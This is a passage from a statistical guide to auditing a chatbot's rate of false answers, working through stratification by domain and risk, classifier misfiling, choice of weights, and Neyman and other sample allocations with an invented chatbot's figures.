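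The user's decision is the best basis for risk levels because it is closest to the potential harm. The auditor needs written rules about what a user could do after reading a false answer and whether the consequences would be reversible. Many queries contain too little information to apply these rules. For example, a nursing student and the parent of a feverish child might ask for the maximum dose of ibuprofen in the same words. The rules should specify how to classify such queries. Treating them as high-risk is cautious, but it enlarges the high-risk stratum and adds some queries asked out of harmless curiosity. Two people can test the rules by applying them separately to the same 200 queries and discussing every disagreement.

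Crossing five domains with three risk levels makes 15 strata, which would require 1,500 fact-checks at 100 answers each, and some strata would be nearly empty. A smaller design uses two risk levels and splits only law, medicine and finance by risk, which makes eight strata. If a quarter of legal queries are high-risk, they make up 0.5% of the invented chatbot's traffic. The auditor would find about 250 of them among 50,000 sorted queries, more than enough for a sample of 100. The rare dangerous queries in other domains, such as the one about mushrooms, could share one additional high-risk stratum.

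### Queries that fit two domains, or none

The query "Can I deduct fertility treatment from my taxes?" touches on finance, law and medicine, so the auditor needs a rule for assigning such queries to a single domain. The rule could be a fixed order of priority that favors the domain where a mistake would do the most harm. Alternatively, the auditor could file each query by the expertise needed to check the answer. This one would need a tax specialist, so it would go under finance.

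The rule for assigning queries that involve two domains can change the results considerably. Of every 10,000 answers the invented chatbot gives, 200 are in law, 30 of them false, and 800 are in finance. Suppose a tenth of the finance queries also involve law, and the auditor decides that law takes priority. Those 80 queries move to law. If 3% of the answers to them are false, as in the rest of finance, the law stratum has 32.4 false answers out of 280. Its rate falls from 15% to 11.6% without any change in the model. Two audits with different rules are not comparable, even if both have a stratum called "law". Recording a second domain for mixed queries lets the auditor calculate the rate both ways.

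Because the falsehood rate is a share of answers, it makes more sense to sort each answer by the message that prompted it than to sort whole conversations by their opening queries, as Ren and colleagues did. Under their method, a conversation that begins with a greeting and moves on to chest pain counts as small talk throughout. The classifier, whether a person or a program, also has to see the earlier messages, since "What if I'm over 65?" could be about pensions or vaccines.

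Sorting answers separately also accounts for requests that become clearer during a conversation. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's agreement with the courts rose from 0.431 to 0.518 when it could ask a simulated user for missing details.

Some queries fit no domain on the list. The invented chatbot receives no such queries, but real users also ask for code, translations and recipes. These need a residual stratum, often called "other". Without one, the person or program sorting queries must either put them in the wrong stratum or drop them. If dropped queries make up 10% of the traffic and their falsehood rate could be anything from 0% to 20%, they contribute between 0 and 2 percentage points to the aggregate rate, a wide range compared with the invented chatbot's aggregate rate of 2.24%.

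The auditor should fact-check a sample from the residual stratum like any other. Reading its queries is also a good way to find domains missing from the list. If many of them concern immigration, for example, that subject should become a stratum in the next audit. A residual stratum can also fill with queries in languages that the classifier handles badly. A better classifier would sort those queries into the ordinary domains, where they belong.

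### Sorting by language model, and its mistakes

Sorting 50,000 queries by hand is too expensive, so auditors use a language model as the classifier, as OpenAI did for its breakdown by domain. The auditor gives the classifier a definition of each stratum, some examples and the rules for mixed queries, then has it choose exactly one stratum for each query. The auditor should include the conversation up to the query but not the answer, because the answer could influence the sorting, and the same queries might then be put in different strata for two models being tested.

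Even an accurate classifier can badly distort the estimated rate of false answers in a small domain. Suppose it labels 20% of the invented chatbot's law queries as casual chat and 1% of the casual queries as law, and makes no other mistakes. Suppose also that mislabeled queries are as likely to get a false answer as others in their true domain. The result for every 10,000 queries is as follows.

| | Filed as law | Filed as casual chat | Total |
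|---|---|---|---|
| Law queries | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Casual queries | 70 | 6,930 | 7,000 |
| All queries | 230 | 6,970 | 7,200 |
| Expected false answers | 24.7 | 75.3 | 100 |

The stratum labeled "law" contains 160 law queries with a falsehood rate of 15% and 70 casual-chat queries with a rate of 1%. That makes 24.7 false answers out of 230, so the law rate appears as 10.7% instead of 15%. The rate for casual chat rises only from 1% to 1.08%. If the auditor takes the weights from the same sorting, the aggregate rate stays at 2.24%, so the auditor can't detect the sorting errors from it.

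Misclassifying a small share of casual queries as law distorts the law stratum's falsehood rate more than missing a much larger share of law queries. If the classifier missed 20% of the law queries but let in no casual ones, the measured rate would still be 15%. If it caught every law query but also let in 1% of the casual ones, the rate would fall to 11.4%, because there are 35 times as many casual queries as law queries.

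The first remedy is to have the fact-checkers, who read the sampled queries anyway, note the true domain of each one. In a sample of 100 answers filed as law, they would find about 30 that belong to casual chat. Removing those leaves about 70 law answers with an expected falsehood rate of 15%. The smaller sample raises the standard error from 3.6 to about 4.3 percentage points, but the auditor can avoid this increase by drawing more answers at the start.

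This check does not find the law queries that were sorted into casual chat. They make up 40 of the 6,970 queries in that stratum, or about one in 174, so a person would have to read 1,000 queries to find about six. That is tedious but takes much less work than fact-checking 1,000 answers. The auditor can also record the classifier's second choice for each query and start with the queries where it was law.

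The second remedy is to correct the rates with an error matrix, a table of how often the classifier files queries from each domain in each stratum. If F is the true number of false answers in law and C the number in casual chat, the matrix gives two equations:

0.80F + 0.01C = 24.7

0.20F + 0.99C = 75.3

The solution is F = 30 and C = 70. Repeating the calculation with the numbers of queries (230 and 6,970) instead of false answers gives 200 law queries and 7,000 casual ones, so the corrected law rate is 30 / 200 = 15%. More strata require more equations, but the method is the same.

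The correction depends on an accurate matrix, and small misfiling rates are hard to measure precisely. If the auditor has people check 300 casual queries, they should find three filed as law, but there is about one chance in 12 that they find six or more. Six would suggest a misfiling rate of 2% instead of 1%, and the equations would then give a law rate of 26%. An estimate of 0.5% would give 12.5%. For a small stratum next to a very large one, it is safer to remove the misfiled queries by hand than to rely on the equations.

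Both remedies can also fail when the misfiled queries have a different falsehood rate from the correctly filed ones. A classifier is probably more likely to mistake a legal question for chat when a layperson asks it casually, and the model may get those questions wrong most often. Suppose the 40 misfiled law queries have a falsehood rate of 31% and the other 160 a rate of 11%. The true rate for law is still 15%, but the measured rate in the law stratum is 8%. Removing the chat queries from that stratum raises the figure only to 11%, and correcting it with the error matrix gives the same result. To recover the true rate, the auditor has to find some of the missing law queries in the casual chat stratum and fact-check the answers to them.

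An audit should report the classifier's accuracy separately for each stratum. In this example, 80% of law queries reach the law stratum, and 70% of the queries in that stratum belong there. For casual chat, both figures are 99%. The classifier misfiles only 110 of 10,000 queries, so its overall accuracy is 98.9%. A reader who saw only that number would have no reason to doubt a law rate of 10.7%.

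## Choosing the weights

After sorting the queries and checking the samples, an auditor has one falsehood rate per stratum and needs weights to combine them into a single figure. For the invented chatbot, weighting by share of use gives 2.24%, as in the earlier sections. Weighting the five domains equally, at 20% each, gives 6.2%, the same as the unweighted result of checking 100 answers from each domain.

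Both figures are correct. The chance that a random answer from the traffic contains a falsehood is 2.24%, while 6.2% is the average falsehood rate across domains, counting rare domains as much as common ones. An auditor who wants to know how much damage the falsehoods could do needs harm weights, which count a false answer about a drug dose more heavily than one about a film.

Equal weights are common in benchmarks because a test with the same number of questions in every domain weights the domains equally. The 44.7% for the Arabic corpus is an equal-weight average. The weakness of equal weights is that the result depends on how the auditor drew up the list of domains. Merging finance, medicine and law into "professional advice", which has a rate of 6.3%, lowers the average from 6.2% to 3.8%. Splitting law into simple questions (5% false) and complicated ones (55% false) instead raises it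 to 12.7%. The model and its traffic are the same in each case, and weighting by share of use gives 2.24% for all three lists.

### What to count

The weights should be shares of answers, but published usage figures often count people instead. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare, but one in four regular users sends such a message every week. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% of US adults ever use chatbots for health reasons. Only the 5% figure could serve as a weight. The other two indicate roughly how many people a medical falsehood could reach.

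Shares of conversations are closer to what the auditor needs, but conversations run longer on some topics than on others. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of the public chatbot conversations in the WildChat dataset, reports averages of 3.13 turns for health and self-care and 2.57 for personal writing, where a turn is a user's message and the answer to it. If health made up 10% of conversations and the rest averaged 2.57 turns, health would make up 11.9% of answers.

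The right correction depends on the data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people who requested and donated their ChatGPT histories. The conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat. The standard deviation was 17.8 turns, so a few very long conversations probably supplied a large share of the answers.

A sample of single messages can still reflect shares of conversations more closely than shares of messages. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's main study of usage, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations. They adjusted the results for the total number of messages sent each day. This does not correct for differences in length between conversations on the same day, so topics with long conversations may have a larger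 share of messages than the study reports.

An audit that counts false claims instead of false answers should weight each domain by its share of claims. Suppose that the invented chatbot makes two factual claims in a casual answer, ten in an answer on current events, and 20 in an answer on finance, medicine or law. Casual chat then accounts for 70% of the answers but only 24% of the claims, while law accounts for 2% of the answers and 7% of the claims. The auditor must multiply these shares of claims by error rates per claim, because multiplying them by error rates per answer would estimate neither the share of claims that are false nor the share of answers that are false.

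### How much people ask about health, money, law and the news

Auditors with access to a chatbot's traffic can measure each stratum's share of queries directly. If 2% of 50,000 randomly chosen queries concern law, the true share is almost certainly between 1.9% and 2.1%. Outsiders have to take their weights from studies of usage, which is difficult.

Chatterji and colleagues sort messages into 24 categories, none of which is law, finance or news. Questions about current events fall under "Seeking Information", a group whose share of messages grew from 14% to 24% in the year to July 2025. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), whose separate study has the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that this group covers topics as different as symptoms, celebrity trivia and legal questions. They used software to find narrower topics in 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in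 India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

Other recent studies also use finer topics. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset about what users think during their conversations with language models, has 36 topics. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* sorts 3.4 million conversations that Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026 into 28 subjects.

| Source | Basis | Health | Finance | News and politics |
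|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages worldwide | Over 5% | Not given | Not given |
| *ThoughtTrace* | Conversations in a research dataset | 5.5% | 9.3%, including business | 0.2% news, 0.3% politics |
| Karnam and colleagues | Conversations of donors in the US and Europe | 10.1%, plus 5.7% mental health | 9.4% | Not given |
| Rutgers University | Conversations of a US panel | 10.2% | Not given | 7.8%, including government and law |
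| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Conversations of donors in India | 10.1% | 17.7%, including ways to earn money | Not given |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Conversations of donors in Brazil | 17.3% | 11.6%, including ways to earn money | Not given |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Conversations of donors in Nigeria | Not given | 3.3%, including ways to earn money | 7.0% current affairs |

Some of these differences are real and some come from the choice of participants. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited people through a website for paid tasks, who are probably more interested than most in earning money online. But the differences between countries are large enough that a single set of worldwide weights could fit every country poorly.

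The definition of a topic matters at least as much. The Rutgers researchers found that 10.2% of conversations were mainly about health, but the share was 22% when they had a classifier read every conversation for health content, including emotional support. Emotional support accounts for only a fifth of that 22%, so it can't explain most of the gap. The rest probably comes from conversations that mention health but are mainly about something else.

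The share of conversations about law is the hardest to find. In the Rutgers data, 53% of the conversations on politics, government or law concern the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. That is about 4% of all conversations, but an auditor might file the tax questions under finance. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026) studies legal questions, and 64.4% of its 2,122 conversations have legal content. That figure can't be used as a weight because the researchers picked conversations that looked legal, and they warn against reading the percentages as shares of use. They also gave more than one topic to 25.3% of the conversations that sought legal guidance. Personal finance was the main topic in 5.6% of these conversations and a main or secondary topic in 8.2%. Shares that include secondary topics add up to more than 100%, so only shares by main topic can be weights.

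Borrowed weights have to be based on the same definitions as the auditor's strata. Suppose an outside auditor measures the invented chatbot's 8% falsehood rate in medicine on questions about symptoms and drugs. Giving medicine a weight of 10.2%, and shrinking the other domains' weights in proportion, produces an aggregate rate of 2.6%. A weight of 22%, based on a broader definition that includes conversations about loneliness and heartbreak, produces 3.3%. The second figure is probably too high, because those conversations call for fewer facts and the 8% rate was not measured on them. If the auditor had sorted the traffic by the broader definition, the medical stratum would have been larger and its rate lower, and the aggregate rate would not have changed.

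The choice of weights also depends on the kind of product. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of usage statistics, covers only plans that individuals manage. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use. Weights based on it could suit an audit of a consumer chatbot but not one of a law firm's internal assistant.

### An update that makes medicine and law worse

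Suppose an update to the invented chatbot cuts its falsehood rate from 1% to 0.7% in casual chat but raises it from 8% to 10% in medicine and from 15% to 20% in law.

| Domain | Weight | Rate before | Rate after | Change in false answers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 70% | 1% | 0.7% | −21 |
| Current events | 15% | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Finance | 8% | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| Medicine | 5% | 8% | 10% | +10 |
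| Law | 2% | 15% | 20% | +10 |
| All answers | 100% | 2.24% | 2.23% | −1 |

The aggregate rate falls slightly, even though medical answers are now false a quarter more often and legal answers a third more often. With equal weights, the average instead rises from 6.2% to 7.5%.

The fall of 0.01 points would be far too small to detect in a sample, so an auditor would report no change in the aggregate rate. Yet the chance that a person with a legal question gets a false answer has risen from about one in seven to one in five.

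### A change in use with no change in the model

The aggregate rate can also fall when the model stays the same. Suppose casual chat grows from 70% to 80% of use and the other domains shrink in proportion, to 10% for current events, 5.3% for finance, 3.3% for medicine and 1.3% for law. The aggregate rate drops from 2.24% to 1.83%, although the rate in each stratum has not changed.

Users may even be getting more false answers in total. If the chatbot used to give 10,000 answers a day and people add 5,000 casual messages on top of their usual questions, casual chat rises to 80% of use. False answers then increase from 224 to 274 a day, while the number of false legal and medical answers stays the same.

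Real shifts in use are as large as this one. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) examined OpenAI's usage files up to September 2026. Programming, math and data analysis together also fell, from 13.5% to 4.6% of requests, while images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. If the falsehood rate for the technical requests were 10 percentage points higher than for everything else, their decline alone would lower the aggregate rate by about 0.9 points.

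A new product feature can have the same effect. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that multimedia use has risen to 7.8% of messages since the company released a new image tool in April 2026. If all the media answers added between 2024 and 2026 were pictures with no factual statements, they would have cut the aggregate rate by about 7% of its value (from 2.24% to 2.08%, say) without correcting any falsehoods. Traffic also changes with the season. In the Rutgers data, questions about schoolwork fall by half over the winter break, so an audit in late December covers a different mix of questions from one in October.

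A change in the mix of questions can also make a model look worse. Karnam and colleagues found that health's share of conversations was 33% larger with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, while programming's share was 52% smaller. People may bring more difficult and sensitive questions to a model they trust more, so a better model could have a higher aggregate rate of falsehoods than its predecessor.

The remedy is to take the shares of use from one period and apply them as fixed reference weights in every later audit. With the original shares as weights, the invented chatbot's rate stays at 2.24% when casual chat grows. Epidemiologists similarly compare death rates between countries with different age structures by applying each country's age-specific rates to the same standard population.

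Fixed weights also allow the auditor to separate a change in the model from a change in use. With W and R for the old weights and rates, and W′ and R′ for the new ones, the change in the aggregate rate is

Σ W_h (R′_h − R_h) + Σ (W′_h − W_h) R′_h

The first sum is the effect of the new stratum rates and the second is the effect of the new mix. If the update and the growth in casual chat happen together, the aggregate rate falls from 2.24% to 1.72%, a drop of 0.52 percentage points. The update accounts for only 0.01 points of this and the new mix for the other 0.51.

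Reference weights go out of date, and a 2024 mix would now badly misrepresent what people use ChatGPT for. When replacing the weights, the auditor can calculate one audit's results with both the old and the new set, so that readers can connect the two series. Fixed weights also don't correct for changes within a stratum, such as legal questions becoming more complicated. An auditor comparing two versions of a model can avoid that problem by running both on the same queries.

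### Harm weights

Weighting by share of use counts a wrong film date the same as a wrong drug dose. An auditor who wants to count more harmful falsehoods more heavily can give each domain a harm weight, which is how bad a typical falsehood there is compared with one in casual chat. The auditor then multiplies the number of false answers in each domain by its harm weight and adds up the results to get a harm-weighted total. The harm weights below and the chatbot are both invented.

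| Domain | False answers per 10,000 | Harm weight | Harm points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 70 | 1 | 70 | 5% |
| Current events | 60 | 2 | 120 | 8.5% |
| Finance | 24 | 5 | 120 | 8.5% |
| Medicine | 40 | 20 | 800 | 57% |
| Law | 30 | 10 | 300 | 21% |
| All answers | 224 | | 1,410 | 100% |

Medicine accounts for 57% of the harm-weighted total but only 5% of the traffic, and casual chat, which is 70% of the traffic, accounts for 5% of the total. The update that left the aggregate rate almost unchanged raises the harm-weighted total by 20%, from 1,410 to 1,689. Because so much of the total comes from medicine, estimating the total precisely requires sampling more medical answers than estimating the aggregate rate would.

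One objection is that the weights are arbitrary. Nobody has measured how many false statements about films are as bad as one about chemotherapy, and there may be no correct answer. With a harm weight of 10 instead of 20, medicine would make up 40% of the total. A company that sets its own weights could choose ones that favor its model.

An auditor who leaves out harm weights is still making a judgment about harm. Weighting by share of use alone gives the same result as setting every harm weight to 1, which few people would defend as a view about harm. Weighting every domain equally is odder still. For the invented chatbot, it makes one false answer in law count as much as 35 in casual chat, and one in medicine as much as 14. Law counts for more than medicine only because people ask about it less often.

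The exact weights often don't change the conclusion. The update removes 21 false answers in casual chat per 10,000 and adds ten each in medicine and law. If a casual falsehood has a weight of 1, the update does more harm than good whenever the weights for medicine and law add up to more than 2.1. This is the case if falsehoods in those two domains are on average at least 6% worse than casual ones.

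In other cases the result depends on the numbers. Suppose a different update lowers the rate in medicine from 8% to 6% and raises the rate in law from 15% to 22%. Per 10,000 answers overall, that means ten fewer false medical answers and 14 more false legal ones. The update reduces total harm only if a medical falsehood is more than 1.4 times as bad as a legal one. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it is, so the auditor should publish the 1.4 threshold and let readers decide.

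Harm weights are easier to defend if the auditor fixes them before seeing any results and asks people outside the company, such as doctors and legal aid workers, to help set them. They also make more sense for risk levels than for whole domains, which mix harmless questions with dangerous ones. The auditor could instead score the severity of each falsehood during fact-checking. This is more accurate in principle, but a few very severe falsehoods could dominate the total, and whether a sample includes them is partly luck.

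No single set of weights suits every reader, so it makes sense to show the results under several. The table does this for the original chatbot, the two updates and the growth in casual chat. The harm points are based on the original shares of use.

| Weights | Original | Worse in medicine and law | More casual chat | Better in medicine, worse in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current share of use | 2.24% | 2.23% | 1.83% | 2.28% |
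| Fixed reference weights | 2.24% | 2.23% | 2.24% | 2.28% |
| Equal weights | 6.2% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| Harm points per 10,000 answers | 1,410 | 1,689 | 1,410 | 1,350 |

The growth in casual chat affects only the top row, and the judgment of the last update depends on how much worse a medical falsehood is than a legal one. An auditor can also search for the plausible weights under which the model looks worst. Whichever weights evaluators choose, they should report the stratum rates alongside them so that readers can easily apply others.

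## Dividing the audit sample among the strata

Readers can apply their own weights only if the falsehood rate for every stratum comes from enough fact-checked answers. Suppose the auditor of the hypothetical chatbot can check 2,000 answers and must divide them among the five domains.

### Deriving Neyman allocation

The derivation of Neyman allocation, the most precise division for the aggregate rate, starts from the variance, which is the square of the standard error. If the auditor checks n_h answers from stratum h, the estimated stratum rate has a variance of R_h(1 − R_h) / n_h, as long as those answers are a small part of the stratum. Multiplying a rate by its weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, so the variance of the aggregate rate is

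Σ W_h² R_h(1 − R_h) / n_h

One more answer from stratum h lowers this variance by W_h² R_h(1 − R_h) / [n_h(n_h + 1)]. In a proportional sample, one more answer from the law stratum lowers it about 13 times as much as one from the casual stratum, so replacing some casual answers with law answers makes the aggregate rate more precise. Morikawa and colleagues show that an auditor gets the best division for any budget by starting with one answer per stratum and adding each further answer from the stratum where it lowers the variance most.

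Replacing answers stops helping once an extra answer would lower the variance about equally in every stratum. Since n_h(n_h + 1) is close to n_h², this means that W_h² R_h(1 − R_h) / n_h² is the same for all strata. Taking the square root gives Neyman allocation, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

n_h ∝ W_h √(R_h(1 − R_h))

For law, the right-hand side is 0.02 × √(0.15 × 0.85) = 0.00714. The values for the five domains add up to 0.1334, so law gets 5.35% of the sample, or 107 of the 2,000 answers. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, an article published by Statistics Canada, traces the rule to a 1923 work by Tschuprow, 11 years before Neyman's paper.

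The square root in the formula is the standard deviation of single answers, counting a false answer as 1 and a true one as 0. When falsehoods are rare, this standard deviation grows much more slowly than the falsehood rate. The rate for law is 15 times that for casual chat, but the standard deviation is only 3.6 times as large. Each law answer is therefore 3.6 times as likely to be sampled as each casual one, but law still gets a small sample because it has so little traffic.

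### Four ways to divide 2,000 answers

The table compares Neyman allocation with three simpler rules. The rule in the last column guarantees each of the four smaller domains 300 answers and leaves 800 for casual chat. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| | Proportional | Equal | Neyman | Minimum of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 1,400 | 400 | 1,044 | 800 |
| Current events | 300 | 400 | 441 | 300 |
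| Finance | 160 | 400 | 205 | 300 |
| Medicine | 100 | 400 | 203 | 300 |
| Law | 40 | 400 | 107 | 300 |
| Standard error of the aggregate rate | 0.326 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.322 |
| Standard error of the law rate | 5.6 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Proportional stratification barely improves on a plain random sample of 2,000 answers, which has a standard error of 0.331 for the aggregate rate. Neyman allocation lowers the standard error by 10%, as much as adding about 460 answers to a plain random sample would. No other division of the 2,000 answers gives a lower standard error, but finding this one requires knowing the true rates.

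The differences are much larger for law. With 40 answers and a standard error of 5.6 points, an audit could easily estimate the 15% rate at 4% or 26%, or at any value in between. Neyman allocation narrows this range to between 8% and 22%, and the minimum of 300 answers narrows it to between 11% and 19%.

The minimum gives a usable rate for law without making the aggregate rate less precise than it would be with a proportional or plain random sample. Moving 600 answers from casual chat to the other domains raises casual chat's part of the variance from 0.035 to 0.061 squared percentage points, but it lowers the other domains' combined part by slightly more, from 0.072 to 0.043. The aggregate rate is 0.024 percentage points less precise than it would be under Neyman allocation.

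Equal allocation gives the least precise estimate of the aggregate rate among the four methods, so it makes more sense when the aggregate matters little. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used it to test automated graders. The sample had 15 items from each of nine models, spread evenly across the automated grades. The paper calls this the standard design for estimating every stratum with comparable precision, but cautions that the results describe the graders' reliability on that sample, not on the benchmark's full output.

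### How large a minimum

The auditor can calculate the minimum for a stratum from the largest standard error that would be acceptable there:

n_h = R_h(1 − R_h) / (standard error)²

If the falsehood rate in law is 15%, a standard error of two percentage points requires 0.1275 / 0.0004, or about 319 answers. An auditor who doesn't know the rate should use the highest plausible one, up to 50%, because rates closer to 50% require more answers. If the rate in law could be 30%, the minimum becomes 525.

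Other published minimums are much lower because they serve a different purpose. The Statistics Canada article gives a lower limit of two units per stratum, since a standard error can't be calculated from one. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for evaluating AI systems, recommends about 50 labels per stratum for methods that rely on the normal approximation. Fifty law answers would still leave a standard error of five points.

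A stratum needs a high minimum only if someone will use its rate separately. If a separate rate is needed for law but not for finance or any other domain, the auditor can check 300 law answers and divide the other 1,700 by Neyman allocation. The standard error of the law rate is again 2.1 points, and the standard error of the aggregate rate falls from 0.322 to 0.309 points.

### Compromises between proportional and equal

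Another option is to average the proportional and equal allocations. The Statistics Canada article attributes this idea to Costa, Satorra and Ventura (2004), who let the user choose how much weight each allocation gets. With equal weights, the invented chatbot's audit would include 900 casual answers, 350 on current events, 280 on finance, 250 on medicine and 220 on law. The standard error would be 0.308 points for the aggregate rate and 2.4 points for law. Both are smaller than under proportional allocation, and the auditor doesn't need to know anything about the falsehood rates.

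Power allocation, which Bankier proposed in 1988, is a similar compromise. It makes each stratum's sample size proportional to X^q × CV, where X measures the stratum's size or importance, q is a number the auditor chooses, and CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a stratum with falsehood rate R_h, the CV is √((1 − R_h) / R_h).

If X is the number of false answers in the stratum, q = 1 gives Neyman allocation. With q = ½, each stratum's sample is proportional to the square root of its number of true answers. Since most answers are true, an auditor can use the square root of the stratum's size instead, without knowing its error rate. The sample then has 894 casual answers, 414 on current events, 302 on finance, 239 on medicine and 151 on law. The standard error is 0.304 percentage points for the aggregate rate and 2.9 for law.

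An auditor could also choose the allocation that minimizes a weighted sum of the errors in the stratum estimates and the overall estimate, as *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* recommends when both are priorities. But the auditor would then have to decide how many points of error in the law rate are as bad as one point in the aggregate rate. Most people would find it easier to say how precise the law rate must be, which again means setting a minimum sample size for law.

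### Checking costs

Checking a legal answer may require a lawyer, while almost anyone can check a film date. If an answer in stratum h costs c_h to check, the auditor should compare how much each extra dollar lowers the variance. Repeating the derivation with W_h² R_h(1 − R_h) / (n_h² c_h) gives

n_h ∝ W_h √(R_h(1 − R_h)) / √c_h

If auditing an answer costs four times as much in one domain as in another, the first domain's sample, relative to the second's, is half as large as it would be if the costs were equal.

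Suppose each check costs $5 for casual chat and current events and $20 for finance, medicine and law. The Neyman allocation in the table then costs $17,725. For the same amount, the new formula allocates 1,472 answers to casual chat, 621 to current events, 144 to finance, 143 to medicine and 76 to law. The total rises from 2,000 answers to 2,456, and the standard error of the aggregate rate falls from 0.298 to 0.282.

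But the standard error of the law rate rises from 3.5 to 4.1 points. False answers often do the most harm in domains that need expert checkers, so adjusting for cost tends to shrink the sample in the domains where precision matters most. The auditor can prevent this by setting the minimums first and applying the formula to the rest of the budget.

### Allocation for harm-weighted totals

If the auditor plans to report a harm-weighted total, each stratum's share of the sample should be proportional to its harm weight × W_h √(R_h(1 − R_h)). With the harm weights from the previous section (1, 2, 5, 20 and 10), the auditor would draw 258 of the 2,000 answers from casual chat, 218 from current events, 253 from finance, 1,006 from medicine and 265 from law.

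Medicine gets half of the sample, although it accounts for only 5% of the traffic. The standard error of the harm-weighted total is about 121 points, on a true total of 1,410 per 10,000 answers. It would be 301 points with proportional allocation, 211 with ordinary Neyman allocation and 172 with the minimum of 300. But the standard error of the aggregate rate rises to 0.489, far higher than with a plain random sample.

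The allocation is also sensitive to harm weights that people dispute. Lowering medicine's weight from 20 to 10 reduces its sample from 1,006 to 672. If readers are likely to apply their own harm weights, an allocation with a reasonable sample in every stratum is safer than one designed for a single set of weights.

### Estimating the rates with a pilot

Neyman allocation depends on the falsehood rates, which the audit is meant to estimate. An auditor who assumes that all the rates are equal gets proportional allocation, and the standard error of the aggregate rate is then 9% higher than it would be with the true rates. Using rates from an earlier audit of a similar model would probably avoid some of that increase.

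Without an earlier audit, the auditor can first check a small pilot sample. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, describe a two-stage method for estimating a model's accuracy. For falsehoods, it works as follows:

1. Draw ten answers at random from each stratum and check them.
2. Estimate each stratum rate as (number of false answers + ½) / (10 + 1). A stratum with no false answers gets an estimate of 4.5% instead of zero.
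3. Calculate the standard deviations from these estimates and divide the remaining budget by Neyman allocation, using the number of answers outside the pilot as each stratum's size.
4. For the final stratum rate, use the second sample to estimate how many of the answers outside the pilot are false, add the false ones found in the pilot, and divide by the size of the stratum.

A falsehood audit needs the ½ added in step 2. For the invented chatbot, the most likely pilot result is one false answer in law and none in the other four domains. Without the ½, those four domains would have an estimated standard deviation of zero, and all 1,950 remaining answers would come from law. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) prevents the same problem by setting a lower limit on each stratum's estimated variance and a minimum sample per stratum.

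Even with the ½, a pilot of ten is too small to learn much about rare errors. With the most likely pilot result, about 1,348 of the remaining answers come from casual chat and 63 from law, which is close to proportional allocation. In about one pilot in ten, at least one casual answer is false. If exactly one is false, casual chat gets about 1,534 of the remaining answers and law only 44, so a single chance finding moves almost 190 answers into the domain with the lowest falsehood rate.

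Research on experiments has found the same weakness. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found that using Neyman allocation based on a small pilot to divide participants between treatment and control can give a less precise result than using two equal groups. This is especially likely if the two groups vary about equally or the outcomes include rare extreme values. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes the loss to treating noisy pilot estimates as if they were the true values. In an audit, the rare extreme values are the falsehoods. Kurtosis, a common measure of how much of a variable's spread comes from rare extreme values, is 98 for a 1% falsehood rate, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

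### Reusing the pilot answers

Step 4 avoids simply pooling all the checked answers from a stratum because pooling tends to underestimate the falsehood rate when the pilot determines the size of the second sample. If the pilot happens to find no false law answers, the second sample from law is small, so the pilot's low rate counts heavily in the pooled average. If the pilot finds many, the second sample is large, so the pilot's high rate counts for less.

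The estimate in step 4 avoids this bias but makes little use of the pilot. In a stratum of 1,000 law answers, the pilot's ten results get only 1% of the weight in the estimated rate, no matter how small the second sample is.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured both problems by simulating audits on datasets that people had already labeled in full. Their pilots used about a fifth of the labels. When they kept the overall allocation proportional, an estimate like the one in step 4 had a mean squared error about 19% higher than that of an estimate from a one-stage sample of the same size. When the pilot guided the allocation, pooling was often more accurate overall but had a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points. A bias of that size would be serious for an aggregate rate of 2.24%, although the biases in a falsehood audit could be smaller or larger.

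Fixing every stratum's sample size in advance avoids the problem, because pooling is then unbiased. This is another advantage of a simple minimum.

### Adjusting the allocation after every answer

Morikawa and colleagues' method, TS-Neyman, adjusts the allocation after each checked answer instead of only once. The auditor starts by checking at least two answers from every stratum. For each stratum, a program then draws a random value for the variance from a range of plausible ones. This range narrows as the auditor checks more answers from the stratum. The program uses the drawn values to calculate which stratum to sample next to lower the variance of the aggregate rate most. The auditor checks an answer from that stratum, the program updates the range, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

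The random draws make the program less likely to stop sampling a stratum too early. If the first few law answers are all true, a rule that always uses the best estimate might sample no more law answers. Under TS-Neyman, a high variance for law remains plausible, so the program will sometimes draw a high value and sample another law answer.

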